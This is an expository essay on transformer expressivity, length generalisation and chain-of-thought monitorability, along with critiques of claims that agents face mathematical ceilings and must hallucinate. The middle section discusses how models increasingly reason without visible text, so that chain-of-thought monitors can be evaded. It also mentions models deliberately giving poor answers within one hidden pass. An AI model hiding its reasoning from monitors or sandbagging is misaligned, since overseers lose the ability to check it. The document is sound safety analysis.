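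Li and Cotterell then trained transformers of this type on twelve patterns, again using strings of up to 40 symbols for training and 41 to 500 for testing. They did 15 runs for each pattern and counted a success if at least one run reached 100% accuracy. The transformers succeeded on all five patterns that the theorem allows and on none of the seven that it excludes. Their best accuracy was 52.1% on parity and 64.8% on the last symbol. An LSTM, a type of recurrent network, succeeded on all twelve patterns, so the training data contained enough information to learn them.

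The prediction was correct in all twelve cases, but the proof does not explain the failures. It relies on attention weights rounding to zero when fixed-precision attention is spread over too many positions. Li and Cotterell used 32-bit numbers and strings short enough that this never happened. Since Hahn's remark about maximum lengths applies here too, a large enough transformer could have handled strings of 500 symbols. The failures are therefore more likely to come from training than from a lack of suitable parameter values.

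Majority is a test case outside the twelve. No machine with a fixed number of states can recognise it at every length, so the theorem excludes it. Yet Hahn and Rofin cite two earlier studies in which transformers learned majority and generalised to longer strings.

Other researchers have tried to predict directly whether transformers will generalise to longer inputs. Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that transformers are likely to do so exactly when a task has a short program in RASP-L, a small programming language whose operations imitate those of a transformer. As Lin and Barcelo report, Xinting Huang and colleagues objected that the conjecture was imprecise and replaced RASP-L with a logic that can count how often something has occurred so far. This logic can express majority as a comparison of two counts, but it cannot express parity. They used it to prove a theorem about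 generalisation, and their experiments agreed with the theorem.

This theory makes correct predictions for both parity and majority. But it concerns an idealised learner, and nobody knows whether the logic covers every task on which transformers generalise. The logic also has the same expressive power as C-RASP. As the first section explained, no formula based on the size of a C-RASP rule can give the length that the training examples must have.

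### Extra tokens and intermediate steps

Small changes in the set-up can make parity learnable. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, added meaningless filler tokens, such as "...", to the input. Each one gives the network another position at which to calculate. Unlike in a chain of thought, the model writes nothing in these tokens and can process them all at the same time.

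In their proof, every filler token represents a gate or a wire of a circuit, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of gates. With enough filler tokens, the transformers can compute exactly the problems in AC0 at fixed precision and exactly those in TC0 at logarithmic precision. In experiments, two-layer transformers in which positions attend only to earlier ones learned parity with filler tokens and appeared unable to learn it without them.

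A likely reason is that in such a network, only positions at the end of the string have access to all the bits. The hand-built network needs many positions that can each compare their own number with the total count, and filler tokens after the string provide them. By the theorem, if precision is fixed, filler tokens cannot be enough for parity at every length, because parity is not in AC0. The trained networks have fixed precision, so their success is another case where an asymptotic limit does not apply at the tested lengths.

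Intermediate results used in training can help even if the finished network does not write them out. The relevant task, *k-parity*, is to compute whether *k* bits at secret positions among *n* contain an odd or even number of 1s. According to a lower bound cited in *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), ordinary gradient training needs a number of examples proportional to *n*^*k*. With 100 bits and ten secret positions, that is 10^20 examples, ignoring constant factors. The difficulty comes from the training method, since a textbook procedure for solving linear equations can find the positions from slightly more than 100 examples.

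A chain of thought breaks parity into a series of easy tasks. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (2024) analyses a one-layer transformer that produces partial parities one at a time, so it only has to learn which positions to combine at each step.

*Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought* (2026) proves that training can then move these steps inside a single pass. The paper arranges the bits in a tree, where each node is the XOR of the two below it. After one training step per layer, each node gives almost half its attention to each of its two inputs. The proof rounds the attention scores to whole numbers after the step, which ordinary training does not do.

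*Learning through Internalization* (2026) uses a curriculum of *k* phases. After the first phase, the model writes out every partial parity, and after the last it gives the correct answer directly for every string of the chosen length. The total running time is polynomial in the number of bits.

These proofs are consistent with Hahn and Rofin, because if *k* is fixed, the sensitivity of *k*-parity stays at *k* however long the string becomes. The proofs do not show that a network can discover the method alone, because training text with all the partial parities in effect reveals the secret positions. The guarantee also covers only one string length. In experiments on related tasks, *Learning through Internalization* found that models that had internalised their steps did poorly on unfamiliar kinds of input, and its theorem does not explain this.

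*Learn Your Own Thoughts* relies less on a teacher. The model forms its own intermediate vectors as it trains on gradually harder tasks. It learned subset parity substantially better than a model trained on the graded tasks alone. But the paper's theoretical analysis assumes that the vector from each phase already contains the correct partial parity.

### From bit strings to language

At least one lesson from these small tasks has carried over to ordinary text. Chiang and Cholak also trained transformers to report whether a string begins with a 1. After training on strings of 10 bits, the networks did barely better than chance on strings of 1,000, because the other positions diluted the attention on the first. If the first token's score is 5 higher than all the others, it receives 94% of the weight among 10 tokens but only 13% among 1,000.

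Multiplying the scores by log *n* fixed this, and the networks reached perfect accuracy on the long strings. Chiang and Cholak made the same change to an English-to-Vietnamese translation system. When the system trained on sentences of up to 20 tokens and translated longer ones, its BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 11.4 to 12.4. When training and test sentences were similar in length, the change made no significant difference. The gain is modest, but an analysis of bit strings had correctly identified a fault in a practical system.

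Parity is a poor model of language. The meaning of a sentence rarely reverses whenever a word changes, so a preference for less sensitive functions may help a language model. Hahn and Rofin say that their results do not by themselves have implications for real-world generalisation. Hahn had made a related point about nested brackets, which the 2019 theorems also cover. People also have great trouble with deeply nested sentences, so human language may seldom need the ability that the theorems rule out.

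Delétang and colleagues also suggested that their results might imply "hard limits for scaling laws", which describe how models improve predictably with more data and computation. Their experiments support this at most for networks that learn one task from random strings and must perform it without intermediate steps. A large language model can write down the running parity, one token per bit, and its training text contains explanations of how to count. Tests on that model would show whether it does so reliably over thousands of bits.

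Even when a theoretical limit shows up in training, it can have only a small effect in practice. Li and Cotterell also trained transformers to continue strings from one of the patterns that their theorem excludes. The best one chose a permissible next symbol 98.3% of the time. At that rate, if errors were independent, a 40-symbol continuation would be error-free about half the time.

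## The argument that hard reasoning must be written down

AI safety researchers have found a reassuring use for the limits on a single pass. If a transformer can perform only so many consecutive steps before it produces a token, it must write out part of its reasoning on hard enough tasks, and people or monitoring software can read what it writes. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended that developers monitor chains of thought for this reason, while warning that the opportunity may be fragile. The authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations. Their argument needs five premises:

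1. One forward pass contains a limited number of consecutive steps.
2. Results from the last layers can return to the first layers only as tokens.
3. The task requires more consecutive steps than one pass contains.
4. The tokens carry the intermediate results in their ordinary human meaning.
5. The behaviour that people want to catch depends on a task of this kind.

Anyone who knows a model's design can check the premises about layers and tokens. The other three are harder to establish.

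### Counting hidden steps

The number of layers is a crude measure of a pass's serial depth, because it is unclear what should count as one layer. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a more exact measure in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They treat everything the model computes over all its passes as one circuit and mark the points that people can read, which are normally the tokens. The *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest path from one readable point to the next, in the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The size limit excludes giant lookup tables, which would make any function shallow.

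Each gate takes one or two numbers as input, so adding four numbers takes two levels, and adding *n* numbers takes log₂ *n* levels, rounded up. For example, a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output has a depth of at most 9. The first hidden layer multiplies and applies the response function (2 levels). The second multiplies, adds four numbers and applies the response function (4 levels). The output multiplies and adds four numbers (3 levels).

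Finding the shallowest circuit is generally intractable, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues count the levels in a circuit that follows the network's own operations. This count is an upper bound on the true depth. In the smallest of the four Gemma 3 models they examined, 22 of the 26 layers attend only to the latest 512 tokens and contribute 169 levels each. The other four layers attend to the whole text and contribute 181 levels each at the maximum length. Reading in the tokens and producing the output add 48, for a total of 4,490.

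| Model | Layers | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 |

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that does the calculation in seconds, though its figures are about 28% higher. It gave a depth of 4,096 for a test model with a *mixture-of-experts* design, in which each token uses only some of the weights, and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. They conclude that this design probably lowers the depth. But part of the gap is due to the test model having only 28 layers and a text of only 512 tokens.

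Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, written at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, changed the definition so that a gate may compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. A standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens then has a depth of roughly

*L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. For the largest Gemma 3 model this gives 62 × (52 + 17 + 17), or about 5,300, less than half the figure in the table. The unit is a convention, which is why Sheffield and colleagues want companies with secret designs to report depth as a multiple of a public model's. By their measure, no open model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

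Writing more text hardly changes the depth, because every token ends a hidden path. Doubling the length of the text adds 20 levels to the largest Gemma model. The depth can rise enormously if the design gives hidden results another way back to the early layers:

- A *looped transformer* repeats the same layers before it produces a token. Running the whole pass *k* times multiplies the depth by *k*.
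- In *latent reasoning*, the model feeds its final vector back into the first layer instead of a token. With 1,000 such steps, a model like Gemma 3 27B would have a depth of about 11.7 million.
- If a system stores vectors in a lasting memory, reads them later, processes them and stores the result, the number of layers and the length of the text no longer limit the depth at all.

Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from token to token, so their depth can grow in proportion to the length of the text. Some of them, such as Mamba, have an equivalent calculation that runs mostly in parallel. Since the definition uses the shallowest circuit, Sheffield and colleagues count only a moderate increase in depth for these networks.

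### Padding tokens and repeated layers

The filler tokens that helped small transformers learn parity add width but almost no depth. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) proved in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers stays within TC0 even with this padding. So meaningless text can support extra hidden computation, but only the kind that the network can do in parallel.

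Repeating layers adds depth. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that if a transformer with padding (filler tokens) repeats a block of layers about (log *n*)^*k* times, it can solve exactly the problems in TC^*k*, whose circuits have majority gates and a depth of about (log *n*)^*k*. Even *k* = 1 is enough to decide whether a route exists through a network of one-way streets, because the doubling method for connectedness works here too. An input of a million tokens needs about 20 repetitions. In Merrill and Sabharwal's earlier theorem, the chain of thought for this problem grew as *n*², or roughly a trillion written tokens for the same input. Repeating layers also requires a huge number of filler tokens, but they would not show a reader any of the route.

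Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, found that results of this kind depend mainly on numerical precision and depth, and hardly at all on the type of attention or the width of the vectors.

With every fixed power of log *n* allowed, these transformers can solve the problems in *NC*, the class that parallel computers can solve in relatively few rounds. If NC does not equal P, as most theorists believe, some problems in P need more consecutive steps than that. This supports the safety argument in principle, but the result is again conditional and asymptotic.

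### How much fits into one pass

The bound still allows many steps of reasoning before anything is written down. The construction by Chen and colleagues carries out a chain of *L* lookups with *L* + 1 layers. A network as deep as Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers, could therefore do 61 dependent lookups before writing anything, given suitable weights. Few people could trace a family tree through 61 generations without taking notes. Tasks with a shortcut need far fewer layers. In the five cups task, 18 layers were enough for 262,144 swaps.

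The layer count also restarts at every token. A 62-layer model goes through 62,000 layers while writing 1,000 tokens of reasoning, and a reader sees one token for every 62 layers. Gemma 3's vocabulary has 262,144 entries, so each token carries at most 18 bits.

Proving that a task does not fit into one pass requires a *lower* bound on the task's depth. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mention planning under uncertainty, which low-depth circuits cannot do in general if widely believed conjectures are true. This limit concerns the worst case as problems grow. No theorem shows that any particular practical task needs more than 11,662 levels.

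### Hard problems without visible reasoning

Models have begun to do more reasoning without writing it down. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests leading models before their release. In December, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reported that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. One of these properties is the need to write out reasoning. According to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

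A September analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, used a wider range of tasks. It suggests that, without written reasoning, Astra has an even chance of solving tasks that take people about 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, was 3 minutes. The estimate for Astra is rough because it got nearly everything right on ten of the benchmarks and there were too few long tasks to show where it fails. The analysis therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of longer tasks and assumed a score of zero on each, which cut one version of the estimate from 150 minutes to 19.

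The results also varied greatly between tasks. Astra followed every chain of up to ten lookups, while GPT-5.5 got 63% of that test right. But Astra solved only 31% of the sudokus and 15% of the KenKen puzzles, which are number grids that usually require trial and error. The time a person needs for a task is evidently a poor measure of how many consecutive steps a network needs.

None of this contradicts the bound, because ten lookups fit into 11 layers by the count above, and even the smallest Gemma model in the table has 26. The bound always allowed this ability, but it gave no way to predict when training would produce it. Adding 500 filler tokens of meaningless counting also raised Astra's score on competition mathematics from 77% to about 89%. Those tokens add hardly any depth, so the gain fits the theory that padding provides room for parallel work. However, several other tests showed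 no clear gain.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) connects the ability to reason without written steps to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Models with lower *perplexity*, meaning that they predict text better, are also better at this kind of reasoning. Some changes in architecture also improve it. The researchers call their measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they scale. draganover's *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026) gives more evidence of this correlation. If better prediction is enough to increase hidden reasoning, a model can become harder to monitor while its opaque serial depth stays the same.

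Researchers disagree about how much Astra's architecture contributed. Press reports described Astra as a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 position paper (The Next Web, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, 2026). Sheffield and colleagues consider it possible that Astra is two or three times as deep as its immediate predecessors.

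The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka rejects the link between looping and shorter written reasoning. According to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*, he thinks stronger models write less because they make fewer mistakes and backtrack less. He may be right about the cause, but a monitor still has less reasoning to read.

### Whether the text reveals the reasoning

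On a task too deep for one pass, the bound guarantees that some information goes through the tokens, but not that anyone can understand them. For example, a model that tracks the five cups with one token per swap could use 120 unrelated English words for the 120 arrangements, and a reader would learn nothing from the words.

Models first learn to imitate human writing, so words in a chain of thought should mostly keep their usual meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that this expectation is weaker if later training rewards only correct answers, and that their calculation needs a human to judge which points are readable. Sheffield and colleagues chose a definition that anyone can apply before training starts, so a chain of thought that becomes garbled during training still counts as readable, and the model's depth under that definition stays low.

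Researchers can test for hidden meanings by replacing a chain of thought with a paraphrase. If the model then does worse, it may have relied on something in the text other than its ordinary meaning, though unfamiliar wording can also lower performance. Even accurate, readable text can leave out the reasoning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a *text diffusion* model, which revises a whole draft at each step. If the answer changes from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next, a reader can see the change but not the reason for it.

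So far, written reasoning has been useful evidence in practice. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that monitors that read the chain of thought did better than those that saw only a model's actions, and that longer chains were usually easier to monitor. In early 2026, OpenAI still found that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning on request. In the AISI tests in December, recent models did this better than earlier ones, though they had trouble keeping it up over very long texts. These tests gave explicit instructions, so they do not show how often models conceal anything in ordinary use.

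No theorem links the danger of a behaviour to the depth of computation it requires, either. A complicated plan carried out over many days probably requires long chains of dependent steps, but deciding to give a deliberately poor answer might need only a few and could fit into a single pass of a model much shallower than Astra. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

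## The claimed mathematical ceiling on AI agents

The case for monitoring assumes that a model can do more by writing text than it can in a single pass. Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, doubt that the extra text helps much. They claim to prove that language models cannot carry out or check computations above a certain complexity, and they extend the claim to *agents*, systems that use a language model to carry out tasks with little or no human help. Their short paper appeared in July 2025 and attracted little attention until Wired reported on it in January 2026. Its proof combines a well-known theorem from 1965 with a count of the operations in one forward pass. The theorem is correct, but the conclusion about agents does not follow from it.

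### One pass against a cubic task

Computer scientists write O(*N*²) for a quantity that grows no faster than some constant times *N*². According to Sikka and Sikka, producing one token takes O(*N*²·*d*) operations, where *N* is the number of tokens in the prompt and *d* is the model's width, the length of its vectors. The *N*² comes from attention, which scores every pair of positions. Their theorem states that if a prompt of *N* tokens contains a task of complexity O(*n*³) or higher, with *n* smaller than *N*, a language model or an agent based on one will "unavoidably hallucinate".

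Web Directions' essay *The Problem with “Mathematically Proven” Claims About LLMs* quotes a different form of the theorem, in which the task has complexity O(*N*³) or higher and *d* is smaller than *N*. This version makes more sense, because *N*³ is larger than *N*²·*d* exactly when *N* is larger than *d*. In the July version, *n* can be any number below *N*, so the task may take far less computation than the pass.

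The theorem is evidently about tasks that need at least about *n*³ steps, although O(*n*³) strictly gives only a maximum and so also covers adding two numbers. The paper also counts a correct answer as a hallucination if the model reached it by accident without carrying out the task properly, so correct answers alone cannot refute the theorem.

A measurement in the paper shows that the formula is a poor guide to the computation on prompts of ordinary length. The small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct performs 109,243,372,873 operations on any 17-token prompt. Its width is 3,072, so *N*²·*d* is about 890,000, which is too low by a factor of more than 100,000. Most of the missing work is multiplication by the weights. The measured total is 6.4 billion operations per token, or two for each of the model's 3.2 billion weights. This work grows only in proportion to *N*, so attention does dominate once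 prompts are long enough. But a task that takes *N*³ steps needs only 4,913 of them when *N* is 17. Even with attention left out of the count, *N*³ would not exceed the number of operations the model performs until the prompt had about 80,000 tokens.

### What the time hierarchy theorem proves

The theorem from 1965 is the *time hierarchy theorem* of Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns. They proved that computers can solve more problems if they have more time. If one time limit grows sufficiently faster than another, as *n*³ does compared with *n*², some yes-or-no problem is solvable within the larger limit but not the smaller one.

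The proof constructs such a problem. A program D takes the text of another program as input and runs that program on that same text for about *n*² steps. If the program answers in that time, D gives the opposite answer. Suppose some program M solves the same problem as D within the smaller limit. When D receives the text of M, it gives the opposite of M's answer, which contradicts the assumption. D takes somewhat longer than *n*² steps, because it has to interpret the other program and count its steps, but *n*³ steps are more than enough.

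This does imply a limit on a single pass, and the limit depends on no unproved conjecture. A Turing machine can simulate one pass of a transformer with logarithmic precision in little more than *N*² steps, so there is some problem, solvable in about *N*³ steps, that no such transformer solves in one pass at every input length. The limit is loose, since a single pass probably cannot track five cups through every list of swaps, a task that takes only one step per swap.

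The hierarchy theorem guarantees only that some harder problem exists, and its proof uses an artificial problem about programs that read their own text. Sikka and Sikka also claim that models will fail at the tasks in their examples. To show this, they would need to prove that each task requires more steps than the model performs in one pass. Such proofs are very rare, which is why P ≠ NP is still unproven.

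### Matrices, lists and routes

One of their examples is matrix multiplication. A matrix is a rectangular table of numbers. The product of two *n* × *n* matrices has *n*² entries, each a sum of *n* products, so the school method takes *n*³ multiplications. The problem itself doesn't require that many. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that takes about *n*^2.81 steps, later methods take fewer, and nobody has proved that the exponent must stay above 2.

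The comparison with *N*²·*d* fails even for the school method, which takes *n*³ multiplications for two *n* × *n* matrices. Two 100 × 100 matrices take a million multiplications. They contain 20,000 numbers, so a prompt that lists them has at least 20,000 tokens, and *N*²·*d* is about 1.2 trillion for a model of width 3,072. Larger matrices give the same result, because *N* is at least 2*n*², which makes *N*² larger than *n*³. The model also runs at least one pass for each of the 10,000 entries in the answer.

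The paper instead sets its threshold at matrices whose dimensions exceed the model's vocabulary size. For Gemma 3, which has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, each matrix would have more than 68 billion entries, so the question would be too long for any model to read.

Another example asks for every string of *k* tokens that can be made from a set of *n* tokens. There are *n*^*k* such strings, so the list soon becomes too long for anyone to write. Calculating how many there are takes only a few multiplications, though Sikka and Sikka claim that a model cannot do this either. With two tokens and a length of 20, there are 1,048,576 strings.

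Their third example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. An agent has to check another agent's claim that a certain route is the shortest. With 20 cities there are about 6 × 10^16 possible routes, and the authors assume that the checker must compare them all. A method from 1962 avoids this by finding the shortest path through each small set of cities, for every possible last stop, and using those results to solve larger sets. For 20 cities this takes roughly 420 million steps, while Llama performed about 260 times as many operations on 17 tokens. Counting operations therefore cannot prove that no model could check the route in one pass, although it does not show that any trained model can.

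This check is probably intractable for large numbers of cities. A method that was fast in every case would prove P = NP. The hierarchy theorem doesn't bear on whether P = NP, and the difficulty would affect people and ordinary software as much as AI agents.

Sikka and Sikka conclude from the example that if a task takes *n*³ steps, checking its result in general takes at least as many, so one agent cannot check another's work. On the programmers' forum Lobsters, the user hwayne objected that this confuses solving with verifying. For many problems, checking a solution is much quicker than finding one, as with the list of 60 numbers and a given total.

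Matrix multiplication is itself a counterexample. To check whether *C* is the product of *A* and *B*, one can choose a random list *x* of zeros and ones, multiply it by *B* and then by *A*, and compare the result with *C* times *x*. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, this takes three million multiplications, compared with a billion for the standard method of multiplying *A* and *B*. A wrong *C* passes this check at most half the time, so its chance of passing 20 checks, each with a new random list, is below one in a million.

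### The work in a whole answer

The largest gap in the argument is that it applies a limit on one token to a complete answer. The formula gives the computation needed for one token, but a model that writes *T* tokens makes *T* passes. hwayne compares the argument to saying that a processor cannot sort a list because it does a fixed amount of work per clock cycle.

Dividing *N*³ by *N*²·*d* gives *N*/*d*, the number of passes that make up the difference. The table uses GPT-3's width of 12,288.

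| Prompt length *N* | *N*³ | One pass, *N*²·*d* | Passes needed to reach *N*³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 (GPT-3's window) | 8.6 billion | 52 billion | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 1.2 × 10^14 | 9 |
| 256,000 | 1.7 × 10^16 | 8.1 × 10^14 | 21 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0 × 10^18 | 1.2 × 10^16 | 82 |

GPT-3 itself could never meet the condition that *d* is smaller than *N*, because its context window was shorter than its vectors. The last column somewhat overstates the model's computation because, like the formula, it counts the work on the prompt again for every token. Real software stores most of those results and reuses them, so the new work per token is much smaller, but the total still grows with every token.

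In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) worked out what the time hierarchy theorem does imply for models that write intermediate text, treating the number of tokens written as the limited resource. They proved that for any reasonable limit *r*(*n*) that is at least *n*, and any ε above zero, some problem can be solved with about *r*^(1+ε) tokens but not with about *r*.

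There is no obvious way for one transformer to read a description of another and run it, so they could not copy the 1965 proof directly and used Turing machines as a go-between. Merrill and Sabharwal had already shown that a chain of *r* tokens can simulate *r* steps of a Turing machine, and that a Turing machine can simulate the chain in at most about *r*³ steps. Suppose chains of *r* tokens could do everything that chains of *r*⁹ tokens can. Then any program that takes *r*⁹ steps could be run in *r*⁹ tokens, hence in *r* tokens, and hence in about *r*³ steps, which contradicts the time hierarchy theorem.

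This result separates *r* only from *r*⁹. To narrow the gap, Le and colleagues added meaningless symbols to the input, which makes it longer without making the question harder. If *r* and *r*^1.01 were equally powerful, this padding would make *r*^1.01 and *r*^1.02 equally powerful, and repeating the argument would eventually contradict that first result.

So every limit on the length of a chain excludes some problems, and raising the limit slightly makes some of them solvable. The limit is a ceiling only if it cannot be raised. With suitable weights, a transformer that writes about *n*³ tokens can solve any problem that a Turing machine solves in *n*³ steps.

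Sikka and Sikka give two reasons for thinking that the extra tokens produced by reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek's R1, do not help. They present this as an intuition and promise a more rigorous analysis. One reason is that each step can still do only the same limited amount of computation and may require more. But a long calculation can usually be divided into simple steps, as in the construction that evaluates one logic gate per token.

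Their other reason, that real token budgets are far too small for many tasks, is better. At one multiplication per token, a window of 256,000 tokens has room for the school method on two 62 × 62 matrices and hardly more. They also cite an Apple study in which reasoning models broke down on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of discs. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, which would not fit in that window. This practical limit on length depends on the size of the window and on what people will pay for, not on whether a task is cubic. An agent that can run code could also print all the moves with a program of a few lines.

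The authors also argue that one could always give a model a task that requires more operations than it performs while responding, but the same is true of every computer and every person.

They do name ways around the limits, including composite systems and combining language models with more rigorous methods. In a passage that Web Directions quotes, they concede that "multiple LLMs working together can obviously achieve higher abilities". This is hard to reconcile with the theorem. Several copies of a model that pass text to one another perform a series of forward passes, and so does a single model that reads its own output. If the copies can exceed the limit of one pass, so can the single model.

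### Whether complexity predicts failure

*LLM Complexity* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether complexity is a useful guide to where models fail, which it could be even without a valid proof. The test covered five open-weight models and twelve standard problems, using lists of 10 to 100 items and no tools. The paper ranked the problems by worst-case running time and by the number of tokens the models wrote. The correlation between the two rankings was weak, between 0.008 and 0.213 depending on the model, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

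In theory, sorting is among the easiest problems, while subset sum, the problem of finding numbers in a list that add up to a given total, is NP-hard. Yet with lists of 80 items, one model needed more tokens to reach 50% accuracy on sorting than on subset sum. Wu and colleagues suggest that sorting requires a long, exact output in which errors accumulate, while a model can often solve subset sum by trying a few plausible combinations. They also used random lists, which are typical cases rather than worst cases.

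Other tests do find that models fail more often on longer computations. *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) reports that models succeed less often on tasks that take an ordinary program longer to run. *The Complexity Ceiling Benchmark* (Chapra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of how reasoning decays as the number of consecutive steps grows. Such a decline does not show that there is a fixed ceiling, because an accumulation of small errors, such as wrong carries in a long addition, would also produce it.

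The Chomsky hierarchy study also concludes that more reasoning time is unlikely to overcome the models' core limitations, because models succeeded less often where they reasoned for longer. But models tend to write more on harder problems, so the same correlation would appear even if the extra time helped. Wu and colleagues tested this better by cutting off the same chain of thought at different points between 1,000 and 16,000 tokens and asking for an answer each time.

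### From theorem to headline

After Wired's report, Futurism ran an article by Landymore, *AI Agents Are Mathematically Incapable of Doing Functional Work, Paper Finds*. The article quotes the paper's wording, which limits the claim to tasks "beyond a certain complexity". The headline leaves out that condition, and "functional work" is not a term in the theorem.

Web Directions describes this as a common pattern. Researchers prove a theorem about a narrow version of some ability, and a blogger or journalist repeats the result without its assumptions. The phrase "mathematically proven" discourages objections, because readers need some mathematics to see which assumptions are missing. The essay recommends asking what the theorem models, whether real systems meet its assumptions, and whether the researchers themselves reject the stronger interpretation.

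*Hallucination Stations* itself extends its claim from a single forward pass to a whole agent. Its theorem names agents, and the paper predicts that reasoning models will have the same limits. The essay describes the theorem as a correct result about a single forward pass and the researchers as careful about its scope, so it puts too much of the blame on journalists' retelling.

Some public replies did not dispute the mathematics. The essay quotes Tudor Achim, whose company relies on formal proof checking, as saying that hallucinations are intrinsic to language models and even necessary for surpassing human intelligence. On this view, a model can guess freely as long as something reliable checks its guesses.

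### What agents did in 2026

That approach had its greatest success ten months after the Wired report. On November 20, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed the proof with Anthropic's Claude over about six weeks. According to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), it was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. The organisations that maintain Lean and its main library confirmed the proof the next day, and other mathematicians have since produced a version of about 76,000 lines. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also checked in Lean, followed on November 23.

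Agents also completed large, ordinary engineering projects. Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026) how Claude, with one engineer supervising, translated Bun, a program of about 535,000 lines, into the programming language Rust in 11 days.

None of this contradicts the time hierarchy theorem, and a theorem about cubic tasks doesn't apply to most of it. "O(*n*³)" describes how work grows as inputs get longer, but the Riemann hypothesis is a single question with no input length. A general method for finding proofs of any statement would face severe limits, but Alpöge and Claude needed only one proof. Translating a program does have an input length, but nobody has shown that it requires a cubic number of steps. No method can decide whether two arbitrary programs always behave alike, and human programmers manage without one by testing.

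The achievements refute the headline about functional work. They also count against the paper's practical claim that agents cannot be relied on to check one another's results, which the paper treats as especially relevant to software. In the Riemann case, a separate program did the checking, so the system was the kind of composite system the paper exempts. These successes do not show how often agents fail at routine work, since nobody counts the failed attempts in the same way.

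The outcome is less clear where no such checker exists. In November the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who works at Stanford and OpenAI, published a proposed quantum theory of gravity, developed with GPT-6 Astra over roughly 400 million tokens. If the model wrote even a tenth of those tokens, it made 40 million passes, and the limit in *Hallucination Stations* applies to each pass separately. Physicists still disagree about whether the theory is right, and no program can check it.

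## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

A language model *hallucinates* when it produces a plausible but false statement, such as a reference to a nonexistent book. *Hallucination Stations* used the word for any failure to carry out a computation properly, and other papers define it in other ways. "Hallucination is inevitable" can therefore refer to several theorems with different assumptions. Some cover every possible computer program, while others cover only models trained solely to predict text. The researchers who proved one frequently cited theorem reject the slogan that people draw from it.

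### A truth built to contradict the models

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function *f* that gives exactly one right output for every possible input. It defines a language model as any program that always produces an output and that passes through a series of states as it trains on more examples of *f*. The model hallucinates with respect to *f* if, in every one of these states, it gives a wrong output for at least one of the infinitely many possible inputs.

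The proof uses *diagonalisation*, a method that Georg Cantor introduced in the 19th century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It starts with a numbered list of models, in which each training state is a separate entry, and a numbered list of all inputs. Here are the first four of each, with numbers as outputs:

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
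| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 1 | 5 |
| Model 2 | 3 | 7 | **9** | 5 |
| Model 3 | 4 | 7 | 1 | **6** |
| Truth *f* | 5 | 3 | 10 | 7 |

Each value of *f* is one more than the bold number in its column, so model 0 is wrong on input 0, model 1 is wrong on input 1, and so on. The argument works for any list of models that a program can generate. One such list contains every program that runs in polynomial time, including all current language models.

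A small change to the definition of *f* makes each model wrong on infinitely many inputs. At each input, *f* now has to differ from the output of every model numbered up to and including that input's number. At input 3, its value can't be 0, 5 or 6, so it could be 1. Model 0 is then wrong on every input, model 1 is wrong on every input from number 1 onwards, and so on.

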